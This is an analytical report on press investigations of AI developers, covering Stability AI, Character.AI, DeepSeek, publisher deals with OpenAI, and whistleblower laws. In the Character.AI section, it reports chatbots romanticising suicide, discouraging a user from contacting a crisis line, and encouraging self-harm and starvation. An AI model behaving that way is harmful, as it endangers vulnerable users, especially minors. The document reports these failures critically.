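- **22 March 2024.** Stability AI announced that Mostaque had resigned. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, quoted him as joking that he had "returned to being a secret agent", a reference to earlier reports that he claimed to have worked as one.

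The Forbes article may have caused Mostaque's downfall. The best evidence is in *Inside the $1 billion love affair*, a Fortune investigation by Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) that drew on interviews with 20 people and hundreds of pages of documents. They found that relations between Mostaque and his investors changed almost as soon as the Forbes article appeared. One person said that Coatue had been keen to promote the company until a few days before.

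The Forbes article probably sped up the company's breakdown, but the same investigation shows that the breakdown had already begun. By the end of January 2023, more than four months before the article, Coatue's representative on the board had told the company it should hire a new chief executive, according to one source. The company was also running short of cash, and Lightspeed, the other lead investor, complained that recent financial figures did not match what it had heard before. Mostaque controlled a majority of the votes, so nobody could force him out, and he said leaving was his own decision.

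Stability AI was worth investigating for reasons that few small developers share. Its valuation and popular product gave readers a reason to care. Many employees had left. Some important witnesses, including Ommer and Holz, had never worked there, so they had no exit agreement to keep them quiet. Investors had put in more than $100 million and had their own reasons to talk.

The accusations were also unusually easy to check. A reporter can ask the World Bank whether it has a partnership with a company, while nobody outside an AI company can confirm how much computing power its safety researchers receive. Forbes showed that the press can expose a small company's false boasts, but its reporting is much weaker evidence about whether the press would find an exit agreement like OpenAI's.

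### How Character.AI's failures became public

Two former Google employees founded Character.AI and opened it to the public in 2022. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. His death became public in October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and The New York Times reported on the case. That was about eight months after he died, compared with four and a half months in the case of Adam Raine, which involved ChatGPT.

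Reporters could then investigate without insiders' help by opening accounts and talking to the chatbots themselves. Soon after the lawsuit, Futurism found that many chatbots claimed expertise in suicide prevention but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide, and that one discouraged the reporters from contacting a crisis line (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

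In December 2024 Futurism also reported on Character.AI chatbots modelled on real school shooters and their victims. According to Futurism's *Character.AI Says It’s Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users*, the company removed those reporters had flagged but left many others online. It later sent an email promoting one of them to an account that Futurism had registered to a 14-year-old. This suggests the company was responding more to bad publicity than to the underlying problem.

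A reporter with an account could have run similar tests before Garcia sued, so the main obstacle in this case was that too few people were looking, not secrecy.

Character.AI's conduct before release is less certain. Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* describes Garcia's claim that Character.AI and Google, its financial backer, put an untested product on the market and used the public as test subjects. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, and Google has said it had no part in developing the product. In the Los Angeles Times' *Teens are spilling dark thoughts to AI chatbots* (2025), Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, compared the worries to those about earlier kinds of entertainment and promised to keep improving. Both companies settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence about testing.

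Kentucky sued Character.AI that same month. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first such case by a US state, so a state acted against a smaller developer before any state brought a similar case against a leading lab. The public version of the complaint had many details blacked out until October. According to The Indian Express' *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges*, the full text cites chats in which the chatbots encouraged self-harm and starvation. It is unclear how those chats came about, which matters because a user can steer a chatbot towards an answer.

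Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory difficulties. The proceedings revealed facts that reporters would have struggled to get from a private company. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) used the court papers to show that the company was still losing a lot of money.

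Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a notice to the court from a coalition of state attorneys general. It cites company records of more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025. More than 2.1 million of these, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. The true share of minors was probably higher, since children often claim to be adults.

### DeepSeek: heavy coverage from outside

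A company can also get a lot of coverage without much investigation from inside. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, ranked second in CARMA's count of chatbot coverage for 2025, but none of the best-known investigations is about it.

Language is part of the explanation, because the staff work mostly in Chinese and few reporters at English-language newspapers know it well enough to read an internal memo or win an engineer's trust. Chinese-language outlets may also have published more than foreign readers realise.

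The legal risks are probably a bigger obstacle. China lets its citizens work for foreign news organisations only as assistants, not as accredited reporters. Since 2023 its counter-espionage law has covered documents and data that bear on national security, a category officials could easily stretch to include a leading AI company's files. A DeepSeek employee who leaked a contract might therefore fear prison, not just the dismissal and possible lawsuit that an OpenAI employee would risk.

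Most of the reporting on OpenAI's inner workings began with people who had left and could find work at a competitor or nonprofit that wouldn't mind them speaking out. Former DeepSeek staff who stay in China have fewer such employers. Unless former staff talk, foreign reporters can't easily learn what DeepSeek's developers knew about a model, though they can still test what it does.

### Why a small company's secrets last longer

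The number of former employees has a large effect on whether a secret gets out, even if people at large and small companies are equally willing to talk. As an invented example, suppose that each former employee has a 1% chance of telling a reporter about a harsh exit agreement, and that the reporter needs two sources to publish. A company with 1,000 former employees would produce about ten sources on average, and the chance of at least two would be over 99.9%. A company with 40 former employees would have only a 6% chance of producing at least two.

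The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, which is unrealistic because one person who speaks may encourage others. A single leaked contract might also be enough, as it nearly was in Piper's reporting on OpenAI. If only one source is needed, the small company's chance of exposure rises to 33%. But an anonymous source among 40 people is much easier to identify than one among 1,000, so each person at a small company has more reason to stay silent.

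Some misconduct would become public however many employees had left, because customers see a chatbot's replies and investors notice missing money. The comparison suggests that the press has a reasonable chance of finding a small developer's faulty product or misleading claims, but a poor chance of finding the terms it sets for departing employees, the safety warnings it ignored or the tests it rushed.

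Anthropic's non-disparagement clauses fit this pattern, although the company is now one of the leading labs. The clauses came to light on an internet forum rather than in a newspaper.

### Is thin coverage proportionate?

Some people would say that reporters are right to spend little time on small developers. A bad exit agreement at a company of 100 people silences at most a few dozen former employees, and a hacker can do less damage with a less capable model. OpenAI's directors also had a duty to the public, whereas a founder who misleads the directors of an ordinary start-up mainly harms its investors. An extra month of reporting on OpenAI may well do the public more good than a month on Cohere.

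The contrary view is that small companies look harmless only because thin coverage leaves serious misconduct undiscovered. Character.AI is the best example. According to the states' notice, minors used it widely without adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025. Several states began investigating only after the 2024 lawsuit, by which time a family had lost a child. Even if a company with 2% of OpenAI's users deserves only 2% as much coverage, journalists should still investigate it occasionally.

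These positions conflict less than they seem to, because it can be reasonable for each newspaper to concentrate on OpenAI and still be bad for the public if they all do. But Character.AI's case, which is famous because something terrible happened, doesn't show that similar problems are common at other small companies. Dozens of other developers may have nothing comparable to hide.

Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

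- **Compelled disclosures.** Bankruptcies, lawsuits and regulators force companies to release facts whether or not the press is interested. If thin coverage hides misconduct, these records should often reveal serious problems at small developers that no reporter had found. Character.AI supports this only partly. The court papers gave the number of young users, but Futurism had described the dangerous chatbots more than a year before Kentucky sued.
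- **Equal product tests.** Researchers could hold the same scripted conversations with chatbots from 30 developers, posing as adults and as teenagers, and compare the failures with each company's coverage. If little-covered products failed much more often, the press would be looking in the wrong places.
- **Surveys of former staff.** Someone could ask people who had left each company what they signed and whether safety work had the resources it needed. The survey would have to reach most former employees of the small companies, because a sample of two or three people would prove nothing.

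On present evidence, limited press coverage is easier to defend for a company that sells modest models to businesses than for one whose product attracts children. Children can't test a product or call on lawyers if it fails, as businesses can.

### Where size misleads

We can infer little about how much harm a product does from its number of users unless we also know who they are and how they use it. According to the states' notice, Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion in May 2026, about 55 times as many. Suppose a Character.AI user were ten times as likely as a ChatGPT user to come to serious harm, because the app encouraged long emotional conversations and attracted more children. Character.AI would then do about 18% as much harm as ChatGPT, despite having less than 2% as many users. Nobody has measured the true ratio, but journalists who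 covered the companies in proportion to their user numbers would be assuming that users of both products were equally likely to be harmed.

A developer's size is also a poor guide when it gives its models away. Stability AI told Fortune that people had downloaded its models more than 150 million times. Once someone has a copy, the company can't withdraw it or see what that person does with it, and the copy will keep working even if the company closes. News coverage doesn't reflect how many such models exist. *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon, 2025) studied 223 newspaper articles about openness in AI from the United States, France and China and found that they concentrated on a handful of models.

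The founders of Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe system more capable than people. A company that follows this plan has no customers who could be harmed or complain, so reporters would have to rely almost entirely on its small staff for information. If the plan succeeded, the company could have one of the most powerful models in the world without ever having had enough users to attract investigation.

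A failing company can also become more dangerous to its users as it shrinks. In November 2026, 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI's user data, according to УНІАН's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів*, a Ukrainian summary of American reports. The data included private conversations, some with children. The only known bidder was a firm registered in Delaware one day before Character.AI chose its main buyer. The proposed contract allowed the firm to ignore users' deletion requests and resell their chats to anyone.

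## Can this reporting be trusted, given its sources and who pays for it?

Readers can generally trust these investigations on facts supported by a document or several direct witnesses. Judgements of character need more caution, because many of the people offering them compete with OpenAI or have fought its leaders. Publishers' dealings with OpenAI create a conflict of interest, though nobody has shown that it changed a story.

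### Sources with something to gain

Many of the most damaging accounts of Altman come from people who might benefit from being believed. Dario Amodei, Sutskever and Murati run competitors, and Musk owns one and was suing OpenAI. According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*, Musk contacted Brockman about a settlement two days before the trial. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America".

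Competitors have spread some claims that had no evidence behind them. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*, described Musk's claim that Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who died in 2024, "was murdered", although the San Francisco authorities had found otherwise. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that Musk and his associates seemed to be pushing dossiers on Altman, and that prominent executives repeated lurid allegations about Altman's private life as fact. Farrow spent months investigating those allegations and found no corroboration.

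His experience also answers the objection well. A source with a stake in the story can start an inquiry, but the reporter then has to find evidence that doesn't depend on that source. This normally means looking for documents from the time, since memories change after people fall out, and for witnesses who didn't get the story from each other. The reporter also asks the company for its side in case there is an innocent explanation. Farrow and Marantz interviewed well over 100 people in 18 months. Farrow spent many hours on the phone with Altman, and he said he left some material out when Altman persuaded him that it would be sensationalist even if true.

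The number of sources matters less than their independence. Suppose each witness has a 20% chance of being wrong about what happened at a meeting. Three witnesses who each saw it for themselves would all be wrong less than 1% of the time. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, all three would be wrong 20% of the time.

A dispute about revenue in April 2026 shows how easily one claim reported twice can look like two separate claims. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, had told staff that Anthropic was overstating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. An anonymous source had given Semafor the same figure the week before. But Semafor explained that the figure was an estimate of how much OpenAI's own revenue would rise if it counted sales through its cloud partner before deducting the partner's share, as Anthropic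 does. The figure was therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's revenue. Readers who discount Murati's word because she runs a competitor have the same reason to discount the word of OpenAI's executives.

Litigants can create a similar loop when they cite press reports in court. The Information noted that articles from prominent outlets featured heavily in Musk's testimony, including its own 2022 scoop about Microsoft. A newspaper that cited such testimony as confirmation might only be citing earlier press reports.

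Reporters usually can't check what someone knew or intended. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board after the WilmerHale review had received the law firm's oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Farrow thought the statement was untrue but acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

When a source has a stake in a story, it is reasonable to demand evidence, but not to dismiss that evidence because of the stake. Sworn testimony has since supported most of what reporters wrote about meetings and documents in the board crisis. Unnamed board members' diagnoses of Altman's personality deserve much less weight, because no document could confirm them.

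### Publishers that do business with OpenAI

OpenAI pays many of the publishers whose reporters investigate it. In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its journalism, for example to train models or answer users' questions. The Associated Press signed one with OpenAI in July 2023. Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider, signed one in December 2023, and the Financial Times did in April 2024. By January 2025, OpenAI had ties to 19 news publishers and organisations, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025).

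Five of the deals cover outlets that have published major reporting on OpenAI's conduct or leadership:

| Deal announced | Publisher | Reporting before the deal | Reporting after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | News Corp (The Wall Street Journal) | Altman's loss of colleagues' confidence, December 2023 | Altman's dismissal, March 2025; the firing of three researchers, October 2026 |
| 29 May 2024 | The Atlantic | Conflicts inside OpenAI, November 2023 | An extract from Hao's *Empire of AI*, May 2025 |
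| 29 May 2024 | Vox Media (Vox, The Verge) | Exit agreements, May 2024 | The Verge's interview with Farrow, April 2026 |
| 20 August 2024 | Condé Nast (The New Yorker) | Microsoft's part in the board crisis, December 2023 | Altman's record, April 2026 |
| 22 April 2025 | The Washington Post | Hurried testing of GPT-4o, July 2024 | Coverage of the Musk trial, 2026 |

OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, is large enough to matter. The Journal reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. That is about $50 million a year, or 0.5% of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion. The percentage effect on profit is larger, because News Corp has already paid for the articles it is selling.

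OpenAI also gives newsrooms grants. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes a programme that began with five American news organisations, including The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Seattle Times. Each would receive $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years. According to the Lenfest Institute, the investigative nonprofit ProPublica joined to explore using AI to sort tips from the public. The project aims to protect sources' anonymity, but someone with a tip about OpenAI might hesitate to send it through a system that OpenAI helped pay for.

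The table is only partly reassuring. It shows that publishers kept printing damaging material after they signed, but it can't show which stories they dropped or never assigned. Editors know who their company's partners are, so they could avoid critical stories about OpenAI without an order from the owner.

Some of the examples are still hard to explain if publishers were protecting their income. Farrow's 18 months of work must have begun in about October 2024, about two months after Condé Nast signed its deal. Reuters licensed its news to Meta in October 2024 and published Meta's internal chatbot rules ten months later.

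Of the thirteen best-known investigations of OpenAI, these five publishers produced four before signing their deals and two afterwards. The drop could mean that the deals discouraged such reporting. But many of the early stories followed from the board crisis, which happened before any of the five had signed, and the thirteen leave out later work such as the Journal's report on the fired researchers.

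A fair test would compare publishers that signed deals with publishers that didn't, over the same months, but nobody appears to have done this. Suppose the publishers with deals went from ten investigations a year to six, while the others went from ten to nine. The deals might then explain three of the four lost investigations, since the publishers without deals also lost one.

### The New York Times' lawsuit

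The New York Times has the opposite conflict of interest. On 27 December 2023 it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, accusing them of using millions of its articles without permission. Eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital sued four months later. Both disputes were continuing in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Articles that damage OpenAI's reputation could strengthen the Times' bargaining position, and the Times has published three of the thirteen investigations since it sued.

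The lawsuit is a poor explanation for what those articles contain. A month before suing, the newspaper published one of the most accurate accounts of the board crisis. OpenAI has also had a strong reason to expose mistakes in the newspaper's later stories. When the newspaper reported on the intruder in the staff forum and on employees' warnings about monitoring, the company defended its conduct without denying the events. The lawsuit could still have affected which stories editors chose to pursue, and a reader can't detect that by checking the facts in any one article.

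Newsrooms deal with these conflicts mainly by disclosing them. Axios tells readers that OpenAI has access to part of its archive and helped pay for its expansion into several cities, but says Axios has editorial independence. Vox mentions its parent company's deal in articles about OpenAI, and The New York Times mentions its lawsuit. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. These disclosures help readers decide how sceptical to be, but seldom include the amount of money involved.

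### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

On 2 April 2026, four days before The New Yorker's investigation appeared, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a daily live technology talk show. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

In a message that OpenAI (2026) published, the executive Fidji Simo promised staff that TBPN, the tech talk show OpenAI was acquiring, would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. She also said that the show would join OpenAI's strategy department and report to the executive Chris Lehane, and that she wanted to use its team's talent for communications and marketing outside the show. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

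The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argues that the promises contradict each other, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff. This is right about coverage of OpenAI. The hosts may be sincere, and the contract may protect them from orders, but viewers can't tell whether the hosts are holding back about their employer. Viewers should treat the show like any other company publication when it discusses OpenAI or its competitors.

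OpenAI's purchase of TBPN probably took little away from investigative journalism, since TBPN did interviews and commentary on the day's news. Farrow pointed out that the purchase happened while he and Marantz were fact-checking their article. The timing doesn't show that the article prompted the purchase, and OpenAI had already been struggling with its public image for over a year.

### Reporters whom philanthropists pay

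The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. Its main fellowship lasts 12 months, according to a donation page titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Bloomberg, Time, NBC News and The Verge have taken fellows.

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) identified two funders of this coverage. The Future of Life Institute campaigns about the dangers of AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, manages the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. A critic can therefore argue that people with ties to Anthropic are helping to pay for reporting on its main competitor, OpenAI.

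In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. According to Tani, OpenAI privately complained to NBC about who was paying the reporter, because the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute. NBC then added a note disclosing the connection between the institute and the reporter's funding. OpenAI declined to discuss the complaint with Semafor, so the public account of it comes from Tani's reporting.

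The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticised the donors' influence. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, accused the donors of steering newsrooms but conceded that no public memo showed orders to reporters.

Tarbell says it never directs assignments or angles, and that it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI rather than their ideology. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows worked under the newsroom's own editors. He also found that some of the fellows' scoops were positive about AI and others were critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which is better evidence of independence than any policy. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a viewpoint.

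The NBC story itself holds up well. Tani wrote that OpenAI was frustrated about the funding, not the reporting. Platformer also reported that OpenAI sent a sheriff to a nonprofit advocate's home with a subpoena, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was influencing such groups. NBC should still have disclosed the funding from the start, since the story was partly about a funder.

The writer Stephen Downes argues that Tarbell exerts influence by choosing who gets a fellowship. This criticism is harder to answer, because a firewall between donors and articles can't prevent that influence. Even if every fellow has complete editorial freedom, a newsroom that receives one will publish more about AI than it would have paid for itself. That may well be good for the public, but it gives donors some power over which subjects reporters cover. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's grants and to the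 programme for journalism schools and newsrooms that OpenAI (2026) announced in September.

Such ties have become common. When Tani asked a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media about the arrangement, that person declined to comment because of a connection to one of the organisations. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow.

### Personalities and consequences

Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, objects to what reporters focus on. He read 104 articles about Musk's lawsuit from an archive of major American newspapers. The articles called Musk and Altman "titans", described their rivalry and even their clothes, and almost never discussed how AI was shifting power in society or what ordinary people could do about it. He cited a rare exception, a New York Times article quoting Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who joked that AI was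 less regulated in America than sandwiches.

Articles that fit this description are easy to find, but an article can contain gossip and still inform its readers. Mint's trial report opens with an argument over whether the jury should see a trophy of a donkey's backside, and later mentions the white pillow that Brockman brought to sit on. It also explains what Musk was asking the court to do and quotes his message to Brockman.

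Roth's case is also less systematic than the number 104 suggests. He wrote an opinion article and didn't say how many reports focused on personalities, so readers can't tell how typical his quotations are. The judge said on the opening day that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, which limited what courtroom reporters could hear, though their newspapers could still have published other articles about the wider stakes. Roth works for Project Censored, a media watchdog, and recommends its guide to covering AI, so he has an interest in finding fault, though that doesn't make him wrong.

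The imbalance he describes is older than the lawsuit. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Industry concerns prompted most of the articles, and industry supplied more sources than any other group. The coverage often repeated companies' self-interested claims about AI. The study predates ChatGPT and is mainly evidence about routine coverage. Investigations are less likely to repeat a company's claims unchecked.

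Investigations still depend on the industry for sources. Former employees and investors know about contracts, computing budgets and arguments among executives, but much less about how chatbots affect classrooms or marriages. Reporters who rely on them will therefore tend to learn more about how a company works than about how its products affect people.

Roth's criticism applies to only some of the investigations. Four of the thirteen about OpenAI are mainly about Altman or the fight over his job. The other nine cover subjects such as contracts, testing, security, finances and users in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for example, investigated ChatGPT users' mental health crises, which are the kind of consequence Roth wants newspapers to examine.

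The New Yorker's investigation is the hardest to classify. It is about Altman's character, but his honesty affected whether OpenAI's board could carry out its duty to the public. Farrow told The Verge that he hoped the article would lead to more oversight of the industry, and he suggested legal protection for whistleblowers and a requirement to put internal investigations in writing. He thinks the pressure to cut corners affects the whole industry, but a reader of a very long article about Altman could still conclude that a more honest chief executive would solve the problem.

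### Altman's reply and the attacks on his home

Altman responded to The New Yorker's article on 10 April 2026, hours after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco house. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes much of his statement. He called the article "incendiary" and said someone had warned him the day before that it was making things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. He had dismissed the warning, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

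He was fairly conciliatory on the substance. He wrote that he was not proud of how he had handled the conflict with the old board, or of being "conflict-averse", which had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. He apologised to people he had hurt. In the passages TheWrap quotes, he does not dispute any particular finding. Avoiding conflict could explain why he gave colleagues inconsistent assurances, but it doesn't show whether he knew they were false.

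The NonZero Newsletter read Altman as suggesting that the New Yorker's article had helped cause the firebombing of his home. The known facts offer little support for that. Police arrested a 20-year-old man the same day, and The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he was probably motivated by fear that AI would cause human extinction, whereas the article was mainly about whether Altman was honest. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities blamed hatred of AI. It also counts gunfire soon afterwards as a second attack, but OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated, according to Platformer.

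Newton condemned the violence in Platformer but rejected Altman's call to "de-escalate the rhetoric". He pointed out that AI company heads had themselves spent a decade describing AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest such threat. If fear of extinction drove the attacker, those warnings are closer to his apparent motive than anything The New Yorker published. But what they wrote doesn't make either Altman or the reporters responsible for the attack on Altman's home.

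Journalists can reduce the danger to the people they write about by leaving out home addresses and checking lurid rumours before repeating them. Withholding documented findings about a chief executive's conduct would be much harder to justify, because the public would lose information it needs and there is no good evidence that the executive would be safer.

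## What did the reporting change?

Press reports changed how OpenAI treated people who had left the company. They also gave a senator his stated reason for a federal whistleblower bill, which was still pending in November 2026. It is much harder to show that they influenced California's AI law, the terms of OpenAI's restructuring or the federal inquiry of 2026. Altman kept his job, and OpenAI's value rose more than ninefold while reporters were investigating it.

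### Evidence from other industries

Researchers in accounting and finance have tried for about two decades to measure whether the press keeps companies honest. The three main studies don't cover AI developers, but they give an idea of how much reporting might change those companies' behavior.

*The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) examined how often reporters report a fraud before the authorities do. Miller took 263 accounting frauds from 1987 to 2002 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had confirmed, and searched nearly 8,000 publications for earlier articles alleging them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), the press was first in 75 cases, or 29%. In most of those cases, reporters were passing on an analyst's research or the contents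 of a lawsuit. In about 27 cases, just over 10% of the 263, they had worked out the story themselves, largely from non-public sources.

Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when a reporter published something new, and hardly moved when the article repeated allegations that were already public. Miller's sample may make the press look more effective than it was, though. An SEC official once said that about a third of the agency's leads came from financial journalism, so some of the frauds may be in the sample only because a newspaper had written about them.

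In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) compared the press with everyone else who might expose a fraud. They studied 216 cases from 1996 to 2004 in which shareholders had sued a US company with more than $750 million in assets, and read about 800 articles on each to find out who had set off the scandal. The cases ended without a verdict, so the frauds are alleged. Employees exposed 17% of them, the press 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

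Dyck and colleagues credited the press with a discovery only if the article cited no other source for it, not even an anonymous employee. By that rule, many investigations of OpenAI would be credited to its employees. Reporters on AI labs have mostly published things that insiders already knew and wanted the public to know, so sources and newspapers share the credit for any change that followed.

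*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examined how companies behave when fewer reporters are watching. It used records of 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 factories, shops, mines and other sites between 2000 and 2017. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at sites that lost a local newspaper with the change at other sites over the same years. If penalties rose by 20% where the newspaper had closed and by 5% elsewhere, they would attribute the 15-percentage-point gap to the closure.

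In the three years after a newspaper closed, violations rose by only 1.1%, but penalties rose by a substantial 15.2%. A declining local economy might both close a newspaper and lead factory managers to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues also looked at closures connected with the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising from newspapers but had no obvious effect on how factories were run. The result was similar. They could count only violations that an agency had detected, so the true increase may have been larger.

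All three studies suggest that press scrutiny falls mainly on large, well-known companies. Miller found that reporters favoured firms and frauds that would interest many readers and were cheap to investigate. Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof* (2007) reports that he saw no sign that advertising revenue influenced this choice. When Dyck and colleagues weighted their cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the share that the press had exposed rose from 13% to 24%, though their sample excluded small companies. In the newspaper study, violations rose mainly at sites owned by companies that were large or heavily covered by the local press, presumably because obscure companies had received little scrutiny to begin with.

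The wider research is mixed. Heese and colleagues describe one study in which companies did not change executives' pay after critical coverage. In another, Russian companies improved their governance after negative articles in the British and American press, apparently because the coverage pressured Russian regulators as well as the companies.

Accounting may be the closest parallel to the AI industry, because four firms dominate it. The University of Arkansas' *Study Finds 'Big 4' Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* describes research on more than 4,000 negative articles that found the firms' audits improved after bad publicity. But an audit is worth little if nobody trusts the auditor, whereas ChatGPT can still be useful to people who distrust OpenAI's chief executive.

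### A test for cause

A change that follows an article was not necessarily caused by it. The case for crediting the reporting is strong if the change came after the story, the company or lawmaker cited the story, no other cause explains the change equally well, and the change lasted.

Citations can understate or overstate the effect of reporting. Companies dislike admitting that a reporter forced them to act, and politicians like to cite a famous story in support of something they already wanted. Whether a change lasted is better evidence of its importance than of its cause, since a company can make a promise in response to a newspaper story and break it a year later.

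| Change | Followed the story? | Did the company or officials cite it? | Other likely causes | Did it last? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases former staff, May 2024 | Yes, within six days | Yes, Altman responded in public | OpenAI was already rewriting its exit papers | Apparently | The reporting caused it |
| Complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, July 2024 | Yes, by about two months | Unclear | Staff knew their own contracts | Outcome unclear | Possible influence |
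| OpenAI's staff hotline, March 2024 | No, it came two months earlier | No | The review after the board crisis | It existed in June 2024 | Not a result of the exit-agreement reports |
| Whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes, by 16 months | Unclear | An earlier California bill | In force, but Congress may replace the law | Possible influence |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 | Yes, by a year | Its sponsor cited such contracts, not an article | The "right to warn" letter | Still only a bill | Strong influence on the bill, no change in the law |
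| Attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI, October 2025 | Yes | They raised deaths that newspapers had covered | Their legal duties, and a campaign by critics | In force | Small influence at most |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, 2026 | Yes | No story named | Deaths, lawsuits and complaints | Still open | Unproven |

Only the release of former staff meets every condition. OpenAI said it was already writing new exit papers, but those can't explain the release because they would not have covered people who had already left. Piper's articles had also angered current employees. The Russian coverage seems to have worked similarly, by reaching people with power over the companies.

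The complaint to the SEC is harder to credit to the press. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers objected to contract terms that could discourage OpenAI's staff from going to regulators, but the whistleblowers had signed those terms and would have known about them without press coverage. The earlier reporting may still have helped, because OpenAI's retreat in May made it less risky to complain. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a public result is weak evidence that it didn't act.

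OpenAI announced its staff hotline in March 2024, together with the results of the WilmerHale review. The hotline was a response to the board crisis, which the press had reported but not caused. Vox's reporting did not lead to it, though Platformer mentioned the hotline that June in the same passage as the softened exit terms.

### The whistleblower laws

Of the official responses, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the clearest connection to the reporting. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). That was two days less than a year after Piper's first article.

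Senator Chuck Grassley's office justified the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by citing the kind of agreements Vox had reported on. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* said that AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were deterring current and former employees from going to the federal government. It described this as the current situation, although OpenAI had stopped enforcing its non-disparagement clauses against most former staff a year earlier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* was more careful and called the companies' use of such agreements "alleged".

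Reporters share the credit with the employees who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024. The letter made a similar complaint and asked for more than an end to gag clauses. It drew attention partly because the public had just learned about OpenAI's contracts. The public record isn't enough to separate the letter's influence from that of the reporting.

The bill has moved slowly. It went to the Senate committee that handles labour law, and 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still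 pending on 5 November.

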